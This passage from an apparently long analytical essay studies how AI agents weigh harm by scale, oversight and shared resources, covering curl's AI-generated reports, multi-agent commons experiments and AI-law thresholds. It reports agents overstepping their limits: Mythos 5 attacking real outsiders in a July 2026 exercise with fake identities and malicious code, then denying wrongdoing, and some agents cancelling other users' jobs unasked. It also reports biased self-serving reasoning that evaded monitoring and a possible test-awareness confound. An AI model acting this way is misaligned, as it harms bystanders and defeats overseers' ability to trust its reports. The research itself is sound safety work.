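| All nine | 14 of 78 (17.9%) | 45 of 86 (52.3%) |

Two nearly equal unsafe rates can therefore have very different origins. Let *u* be the unsafe rate before an edit and *f* the share of safe cases that the edit turns unsafe. If the edit never makes an unsafe agent safe, the rate afterwards is

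$$u + f(1-u).$$

For this to equal 57% with *f* at 17.9%, the scale scenarios must have started at about 48%. For oversight, 60% with *f* at 52.3% implies a starting rate of only 16%. These starting rates are rough because the flips come from a small subset of the scenarios, with at most 14 cases per model. Still, most of the failures in the scale scenarios probably existed before anyone changed the number of people.

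The 17.9% figure isn't evidence that agents take scale into account, either. An agent that ignored the number of recipients would act the same way before and after the edit, except by chance, and so would produce few flips. An agent that considered the number should become more careful as it rises. The most informative cases are those in which the agent acted unsafely towards one person but stopped to ask when the same action would reach a thousand. These would be hard to collect from this test because its safe or unsafe label, like the severity scales some operators use, doesn't change with the number of victims.

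A cleaner experiment would fix the harm to each person and raise only the number of people until the agent asked for approval. Under the gate rule, the agent should ask about the shop's message at 200 readers, where the expected harm reaches $20. An agent that asked at 20 readers or at 2,000 would be off by a factor of ten. One that behaved the same way for five readers and five million would be ignoring the number of readers.

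The reaction to oversight is odd. If a reviewer would have stopped half of all harmful actions, removing the reviewer doubles the expected harm of acting, so the agent ought to take more care. This may be partly because many agents stay safe by asking the user to confirm, and some of the edits make the user unavailable. In one scenario, an agent is about to send customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers to an outside marketing agency. Eight of the nine models avoided sharing the file in the original version. When the scenario was edited so that the user approved sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and then went away, all nine sent it, and most now described the same file as ordinary contact information. The customers hadn't agreed to anything in either version, but the edit changed what the user had authorised as well as who was watching, so it isn't a pure test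 of oversight.

### Choosing between harms

Other researchers have asked models directly to compare larger harms with smaller ones. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries from a fatal illness, and worked out from the choices how much value each outcome had for the model. A logarithmic curve described the results well:

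$$U(N) = a \ln N + b.$$

On such a curve, going from 10 people saved to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. So the models did respond to the number of people affected, but to the ratio between numbers rather than the difference. They also valued some people's lives more than others. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a valuation error that few operators would think to look for.

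The flattening would matter most when an agent has to weigh a small chance of a huge harm. Suppose an agent measured the badness of *N* deaths as ln(1 + *N*). A 10% chance of a million deaths would score 0.1 × 13.8, or about 1.4, while ten certain deaths would score 2.4. The agent would choose the gamble, although the gamble kills 100,000 people on average. It isn't clear that any model reasons this way. A model may prefer saving 1,000 people to saving 100 about as reliably as it prefers 100 to 10 because each pair is equally easy to tell apart. In that case, the curve measures ease of comparison as much as value. But Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to value a gamble at roughly the average value of its outcomes, which is a reason to take the curve seriously as a measure of value.

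Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether the size of a harm affects a model's own choices. They gave Qwen2.5-32B a goal that it could keep only by causing harm, ranging from short delays to 100 deaths. In separate questions, the model judged which of two harms was worse, and a single severity scale agreed with 98% of those judgments. A second scale did the same for how much each goal mattered.

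Adding the two scales together then predicted the model's choices. A more severe harm made it more likely to refuse, a more important goal made it more likely to do the harm, and the two explained more than half of the variation in conflicts the researchers had left out of the fitting. This resembles a crude cost-benefit analysis, in which severity alone doesn't rule an action out because a more important goal can outweigh it. The harms differed in kind as well as in number, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat a delay for one person compared with the same delay for a million.

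In a more realistic version, the model had to find out about the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox. It did harm less often there, but that isn't as reassuring as it sounds. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reaches a decision}) \times P(\text{harm, if it decides}).$$

If an agent reaches a decision in a fifth of its runs and chooses harm in half of those, its harm rate is 10%. An agent that always reaches a decision and chooses harm a tenth of the time has the same rate but is much safer to rely on. In the mailbox and similar settings, the low harm rate came mostly from runs in which the agent never reached a decision.

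### Seeing a risk and taking it anyway

A correct estimate is of little use if the agent goes ahead regardless. Yuzhi Tang and colleagues (2025) compared what agents know about risks with what they do. The models they tested correctly answered more than 98% of general questions about risk, such as whether a command that wipes a disk is dangerous. The models were much worse at spotting the same risks in a record of an agent at work, and when acting as agents themselves, they avoided the risky action less than 26% of the time.

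The newer models in AURA-Eval did better, and they were much safer when their written reasoning treated the risk as a reason for concern. On items with no safe way to comply, Claude Opus 4.6 raised such a concern 77% of the time. It acted unsafely in 22% of those cases, compared with about 66% of the rest. Better recognition of risk would probably help, but easy scenarios may explain part of the difference, because an obvious risk is easier both to notice and to avoid.

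However, noticing the risk would not prevent every unsafe response. If Opus 4.6 had noticed every risk and then behaved as it does now after noticing one, its unsafe rate on these items would have dropped from 32% to 22%. For the other four leading models, the same calculation lowers the range from 27–40% to 13–17%. In the scale scenarios, 186 of 237 unsafe responses followed reasoning that showed no concern about the risk, and in another 50 the model named the risk but took it anyway.

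In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open models to find out why a model might choose an action it judges should be blocked. In a simulated workplace, they had each model do two tasks: judge whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked, and choose its own next action. They focused on actions that were possible but against the stated rules, and found cases in which a model judged that an action should be blocked and still preferred it to the alternatives.

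The evidence is against the explanation that the model loses track of the danger when it switches from judging to acting. The researchers trained a simple detector on the models' internal activity during judging, and it could still pick out forbidden actions from the activity during acting. It scored between 0.76 and 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then nudged that activity. One nudge reliably pushed a model's judgement towards "block", and another of the same size pushed the model away from choosing the forbidden action. At a standard strength, the judgement nudge had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the model's choice of action as the action nudge did. Although the model had the information, the activity that controlled its verdict had little effect on its behaviour. One model, Mistral, was a partial exception. When a change in Mistral was large enough to turn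 its written verdict from "allow" to "block", its later action also shifted strongly. Having an agent write its verdict before it acts may therefore help somewhat.

This is compatible with another of Jaipersaud and Creager's results, that their model's one-word choice between doing harm and refusing predicted its next tool call almost perfectly. They asked the model which option it would take, whereas Chen and colleagues asked whether an action was permitted. A model can correctly say whether an action is permitted without acting on that answer. Asking an agent what it will do is therefore probably the better way to predict its behaviour, though each of these results comes from a few models in artificial settings. A gate doesn't depend on the link between an agent's judgement and its behaviour, because the gate's verdict determines whether the action runs.

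### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the gap between judging and acting affected real people outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted on the live internet against people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

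In the worst case, Mythos 5 chose a public software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, then used fake identities to write to real people and to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Another member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code on an isolated system. The agent briefly gained access to that system, and the person who had opened the code warned everyone else. When people objected, the agent denied that anything was wrong.

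AISI found no evidence of resulting harm in the real world, but people did lose time. The maintainer had to deal with the code and the pressure, the person who tested the code had to investigate, and GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help remove what the agent had left behind and notify its users. Those hours belong in *H*, however small they are compared with the harm that might have happened. If the attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding, and 10,000 people used the software and would each have lost $100, its expected harm when it began was $10,000, regardless of who would have been liable.

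AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. The programmer Willison (2026) called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

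### Telling the model that its target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as characters in the exercise. If it believed that, its estimate of the harm had a boundary error, and correcting the error should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, at the point where it was about to submit the code, and replaced the internet with a simulator. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Some copies of the model continued the task, and others answered questions about it.

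Once the information had been inserted about four times, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still went on to attack in every run, even with all 16 insertions.

Adding a section that told the model not to attack worked far better than giving it 16 facts about the victim, although 3 out of 25 runs still ended in an attack. This is a strong argument, at least for models like this one, for giving agents firm rules about outsiders instead of relying on them to work out the harm.

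The replay tests something more basic than scope neglect, because the only question was whether there was a real victim at all. The model was not told that the software had a thousand users and then a million. The presence of a real victim should matter more than any later increase in the number of victims, because it raises the estimate above zero.

Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

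The models' written reasoning suggests that many attacks involved no estimate of harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 considered whether the maintainer was real, its reasoning was often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file.

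Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and looked for them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 used them most, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. The bias resembles a project promoter's. The researchers suspect it comes from training that favours finishing the task, but they had no access to the training and their evidence is indirect.

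Even sincere doubt about whether the maintainer existed wouldn't have justified the attack. Suppose an action would cost a real person $1,000 and a gate holds anything with an expected harm above $20. The gate should release the action only if the chance that the person is real is 2% or less. Mythos 5 was nowhere near that certain that the maintainer was simulated. Treating "probably simulated" as "simulated" is a probability error that is easy to make in tests, where most of the people an agent meets are invented.

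One-sided reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking the agent. Anthropic investigated one of its own incidents and concluded that its monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's explanations made its actions look acceptable. A check that relies on the agent's account of who is affected will repeat any mistakes in that account, so it needs another source for that information.

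### Newer models

To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises in which a model had already failed several times and could attack an outsider instead. They ran eight models and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider. When a model stopped before doing so, they noted the main reason it gave.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
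|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

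GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't find a way to continue. A more capable model that treated outsiders the same way might not have stopped.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in July "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's newer models did far better in these exercises but were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is in a test, the 0% and 1% in the table may not carry over to ordinary work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently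 credit the training.

GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite difficulty because it correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its 32% rate may therefore be higher than its rate against people it took to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said that a real maintainer was simulated.

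## Many agents drawing on the same shared resource

In July 2026 one agent wasted a few hours of a volunteer maintainer's time, but the volunteers who maintain curl have lost far more time to many people who each did something small and often well meant. curl is a free program for moving data across the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can report a security flaw in it, and from 2019 the project paid a bounty for genuine ones. Once chatbots could write a plausible report in minutes, people began to report flaws that didn't exist.

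In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the security team was receiving about two reports a week. About 20% were what he called AI slop, and only 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each.

### What a report costs

One bad report therefore takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. If 3.5 people spend an hour each, at $60 an hour, it costs $210. Two reports a week make 104 a year, and about 99 of those would not be vulnerabilities:

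$$99 \times 3.5\text{ hours} \times \$60 \approx \$20{,}800\text{ a year}.$$

The shortest and longest times give a range of about $9,000 to $71,000. The slop alone comes to about $4,400. Some of the other reports described ordinary bugs worth fixing, so not all of the $20,800 was wasted.

By July 2025 curl had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each, so someone with a 1% chance of being right could expect to earn $11 from a report that cost the maintainers $210. A gate that counted only the sender's costs would release the report. Correcting this boundary error by including the maintainers' costs would be enough to hold even a single bad report.

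The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. It also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws, but returned within a month. *curl security moves again* (2026) called leaving a mistake. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described genuine vulnerabilities. Ending the bounty may have put off some careless reporters, but maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they were seeing the same trend, so better AI models are probably the main reason for the change.

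A later post, *ignore the slop*, confirms that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring. But by May, more than one report a day was arriving. If each still took 3.5 hours, the team's work changed as follows.

| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 2 | 7 |
| Share that were genuine vulnerabilities | 5% | 15–16% |
| Hours of work a week | 7 | 24.5 |
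| Hours of work per genuine vulnerability | 70 | 23 |

The work needed to find each vulnerability fell by two thirds, while the total work more than tripled. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he wrote in 2025 that some colleagues might have only three hours a week for it. Suppose the other six each have three hours a week, or 18 in total, and each report takes 2.5 of those hours. Two reports a week would use 5 hours, and seven would use 17.5. An eighth would take the same 2.5 hours as the first, but only half an hour would be left.

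Many of these reports do good. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find and report one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine in rare conditions. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* announced the release that fixed this flaw and 21 others. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a batch of 45 findings from the same scanner contained five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs.

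A gate that correctly weighed one such report, including the maintainers' time it would take, would usually be right to release it. Problems arise because there are many reports and some are duplicates. etn.se's *New problem* notes that reports of the same flaw can arrive several days in a row. A second report takes up maintainers' time without protecting anyone, but its sender can't know that someone has already reported the flaw.

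### One agent for everyone, or one each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when agents compete like this on behalf of different people. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with team members able to message one another.

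| Setting | What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers running AI jobs overnight | A budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers with fixes to release | One or two machines that test code | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients phoning a clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

For the researchers and programmers, 100% means the most valuable set of jobs or fixes that the shared resource allowed. For the clinic, it means that every urgent patient got an appointment in time and that every patient who lost a slot got another. In the fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips together, the single agent honoured a particular request from one user about twice as often as the teams did.

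The researchers' budget was too small to cover every job, so the agents had to drop the less important ones, but teams often failed to do this. Agents used tokens on jobs that never finished, and many agents in larger teams did nothing at all. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Poor communication explains only part of the loss. In the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team missed the deadline for one of these patients, at least one agent had all the details by the end. Poor communication mattered more for the group orders. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before seeing it.

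GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because some of the lost jobs mattered less than the ones that replaced them. The group's total alone doesn't show what the owners of those jobs lost.

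The single agent has the advantage of reading every request before it acts, which strangers can rarely do. Its score is best used to measure how much a group loses when its members act separately.

### Two extra tons of fish

The loss can be far larger when the resource has to renew itself. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates five copies of a model fishing a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch, and then they all see the catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses. The agents can safely take ten tons each from a full lake, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100.

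Suppose one agent takes 12 tons in the first month instead of ten, and everyone takes ten tons a month after that. The stock at the start of each month is 100, 96, 92, 84, 68 and then 36 tons, and the agents empty the lake in the sixth month. The shortfall doubles every month because the missing fish would have bred. Over a year the group catches 288 tons instead of 600, so taking two extra tons leads to a loss of 312. If the others notice and the group takes four tons less in the second month, the lake recovers completely and the net loss is two tons. The harm from the same act therefore depends almost entirely on what everyone does next.

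Piatti and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river. Eight of the 13 models in their main results never sustained a resource for the full 12 months. The best model, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of its runs.

They then added a reminder to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The reminder was based on the old moral question "What if everybody does that?" With it, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The reminder included the sustainable amount as well as raising the question, so the agents didn't have to calculate that amount themselves.

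Newer models do better, though not all of them. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that GPT-5 kept a similar shared pool from collapsing in every run and used it with full efficiency. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder fishery where an agent that catches too little eventually starves. When fish were plentiful, all five agents survived the whole game in 52.5% of runs. That figure rose to 75% when the agents could write binding laws, such as limits on each catch, but Rehm made enough comparisons that a gain of this size could still be luck. Laws barely helped when the lake had too few fish to feed all five agents.

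Asking "what if everyone did this?" corrects the error of ignoring how small harms add up. An agent that dismisses taking two extra tons as harmless has to consider what happens if all five agents do the same, including the effects in later months. This assigns each act the average harm of all such acts, which is a reasonable estimate when nobody can predict the effect of one more.

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same overcorrects when the others aren't going to. Suppose a hundred people find the same flaw in curl. If they all report it, the 99 duplicates waste about 350 hours, so each person might conclude that reporting is wrong. But if nobody reports it, the flaw stays open. The best result is for one person to report it, and the question can't produce that answer because it assumes everyone acts alike.

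The question can also make agents too cautious. Piatti and colleagues noticed that some models, such as GPT-4-turbo, already argued for catches below the sustainable limit. If five agents each take eight tons a month when ten would be sustainable, they needlessly give up 120 tons of fish over a year. An agent should therefore also ask how many others are likely to act and what one more act would add.

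### When nobody checks the whole

Agents that share a goal can still fail to add up the effects of their separate work. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. In the exercise, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and every patient whose sepsis is missed dies. The agents couldn't meet both the safety target and the cost target, so they had to choose between them.

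With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test set had 28 patients with sepsis, so about 17 more of them would have died. The hospital would save $3,500 on each of those 17 patients, while American regulators have valued a life at $9.1 million, about 2,600 times as much.

The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five or less for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So testing a model alone, or on one team task, is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

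Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it was missing patients, they more often left the fault unfixed because it was outside their own part of the work. Three facts about each run (whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it) statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. The link was weaker in the news task, and another AI model did the labelling, so the explanation is better supported for the sepsis task than in general.

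Teams did best when one coder was the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together these measures brought teams close to the single agent in nearly every case. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat or having agents review one another's work. An operator who approves a team's work should also check the assembled result, even if each of the eight parts has already passed.

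### Copies make the same mistake

Every member of these teams was a copy of one model, and so were the five fishers. Using copies makes errors in estimating harm worse, because copies tend to be wrong in the same direction, while unrelated errors mostly cancel in a large total.

Suppose that each of *n* estimates is typically wrong by *σ*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical error in the total is then

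$$\sigma\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

The table uses 10,000 estimates, each typically wrong by $20. Its last column gives the number of unrelated estimates whose average would be equally accurate.

| Correlation | Typical error in the total | Equivalent number of unrelated estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | $20,100 | 99 |
| 0.1 | $63,300 | 10 |
| 1 | $200,000 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect between two agents, makes the total ten times less accurate. At a correlation of 0.1, asking another 10,000 copies would barely improve the estimate. For the same reason, a gate that runs on the same model as the agent is likely to miss some of the harms that the agent missed.

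Copies of a model also crowd onto the same resource. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents each had one job to run and a choice of two servers. The larger server could finish six jobs and the smaller two. All the agents learned that a job had just succeeded on the larger server, and none could see what the others were choosing. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose the larger server, so about six jobs finished when eight could have. If each agent had chosen the larger server at random with 74% probability, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished.

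Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it. The average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine agents received the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12, so the gain came from the differences between the agents' inputs. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and kept sending every job to the larger server. *Adaptive Load Balancing*, a study from the 1990s, found the same kind of crowding in simple learning programs, which did worse when they shared information because they all moved to the least busy resource and overloaded it.

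In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg writes that whenever the curl project announces a set of fixes, many researchers immediately have AI models search for similar mistakes. Imagine 100 agents that each have a 7% chance of sending a report in a given week. If they act independently, curl gets about seven reports a week and hardly ever more than 14. If the same event triggers them all, curl gets 100 reports in 7% of weeks and none in the rest. The average is the same, but a team that has time for seven reports a week can't handle 100 at once.

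### Gates, budgets and charges

Deciding whether to allow each action separately works badly when many agents share a resource, because the harm of one action depends on how many others are taking place. The alternatives are to limit total use or put a price on it.

| Control | What somebody has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on each action | The harm one more action would do | Agents can't see what others are doing |
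| Budget for the total | How much the resource or the victims can bear | It doesn't decide who gets a share |
| Rate limit for each sender | Who the sender is | A sender can open more accounts |
| Charge for each action | The harm a typical action does | It can keep out people who can't pay |

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and each action costs strangers three cents. The agents and the gate are copies of one model, which estimates the harm at only 1.5 cents per action. With a threshold of 1.6 cents per action, the gate approves every action, and strangers lose $300 a day. If the company instead sets a total budget of $20 of estimated harm a day, the agents have to stop after 1,333 actions, which cause $40 of actual harm. The shared error doubles the harm that the budget allows, but the budget still limits the harm unless the model's estimate is zero. To cover that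 case, the company also needs a cap on the number of actions.

A company's harm budget covers only its own agents. If a thousand companies each allow $20 of harm a day to the same people, those people can lose $20,000 a day. Whoever runs the shared resource is often the only one who can see the total. The maintainers of curl were in that position, and they accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, as *curl summer of bliss* announced. They feared a surge when they reopened on 3 August, but only seven reports arrived that week. At the spring's rate, about 30 would have been waiting, so the pause seems to have prevented many reports rather than just delaying them.

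The risk was that a serious flaw would have to wait too. In May, Stenberg noted that curl had last published a high-severity flaw in October 2023. If such flaws turn up about once every three years, a 33-day closure has about a 3% chance of delaying one, though AI tools have probably raised that chance.

In October the project tried to increase its capacity instead. Reports of less serious flaws now go to a public page where anybody can help assess them. Stenberg admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report. He also admits that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, so he limits it to less serious ones.

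Limits on each sender have worked less well. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but Stenberg points out that they can open a new account. A limit on each agent would have the same weakness, because an operator can start more agents.

A charge would make senders use what they know about their own reports. Suppose curl brought back its average reward of $1,100 and asked for a deposit of $210, the cost of a bad report, which the sender would lose if the report was worthless. Sending it would pay only if the chance *p* of being right satisfied

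$$1{,}100\,p > 210\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.16.$$

Without a deposit, any chance of success is enough to justify submitting a report that takes no effort to write. Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee in 2025 but thought it was a rather hostile step for a project that wants to be open to everyone. A deposit that is trivial for a company could also stop a student who has found a real flaw from reporting it.

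A charge suits harm that grows steadily, because a slightly wrong price lets through only slightly too many actions. A cap is safer when the resource can collapse, as in the lake. A small mistake in the price of fish could let the agents take 52 tons a month instead of 50, and the stock would be gone in five months.

Even a well-chosen cap doesn't settle who gets what. In a test by Paliskara and colleagues, agents working for researchers had a fixed token budget but achieved only 30% of the possible value. Adding an agent to direct the others, with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, made teams of four and eight outperform the single agent that served everyone. For the group orders, putting one agent in charge of payment made almost no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that Opus 5's teams had got wrong, 45.5% came out right with no change and 47.4% with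 one agent in charge. Blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages raised the share to 73.1%.

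## What the law counts as serious harm

The maintainers of curl could stop accepting reports for a month. Most people who lose a little time or money to somebody else's agent have no such control, so they depend on the law. Some laws make companies assess or report risks above a certain level, and others let injured people sue afterwards. Both kinds of law handle a disaster better than a loss spread across millions of people.

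### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026 and covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to either of two harms "arising from a single incident": more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.

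The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a plan for managing these risks. Every frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. A loss of control that injures one person qualifies, but a purely financial loss has to exceed a billion dollars. An earlier draft set the threshold for deaths at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At the regulators' value of $9.1 million per death, 51 deaths come to about $464 million,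 so the final law's financial threshold is roughly twice its threshold for deaths.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in rewritten form on March 27, 2026, will take effect on January 1, 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, 2026). Its definition has the same thresholds as California's and also uses the words "single incident" (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred, which is less time than California allows (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The attorney general enforces this, and the act gives injured people no new right to sue (Public.Law, *N.Y. General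 Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold and gives no figures. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) explains that providers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include ones that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

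In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The reporting duty for high-risk systems will probably matter little before then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

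The AI Act also includes an assessment based on the people affected instead of on incidents. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies, providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance will have to describe which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. This should reduce boundary error, because a lender that has to list the people affected is less likely to forget the applicants it turns down. It does less to reduce aggregation error, because the lender doesn't have to count the people in each group or add up their losses.

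### Ten million losses of $200

If a company's billing agent added a false $200 fee to the accounts of 10 million people over a year, in separate transactions, those people would lose $2 billion in total, twice the financial threshold in California and New York.

Whether anyone has to report it depends partly on the words "single incident", which SB 53 doesn't define. If one faulty update caused every charge, a lawyer could argue that the update was the incident. That argument is much weaker if the agent decided to add the fee separately each time. Reporting also depends on the type of conduct. Adding a false fee might count as theft by false pretence, but steering each customer to a legal deal that is $200 worse probably would not, so it wouldn't trigger the duty even if all 10 million customers lost the money in the same second. The duty falls on the model's developer, but the company that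 runs the agent may be the only one that knows about the fees.

| Rule | Does it apply to the $2 billion loss? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the losses count as one incident and the agent stole, hacked or escaped control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same |
| EU "serious incident", high-risk systems | Unlikely, since a billing agent is not normally a high-risk system |
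| EU "widespread infringement" | The definition could fit, but the reporting duty has the same limit |
| U.S. and New York consumer law | Yes, if the practice is deceptive or unfair, but nobody has to report it |

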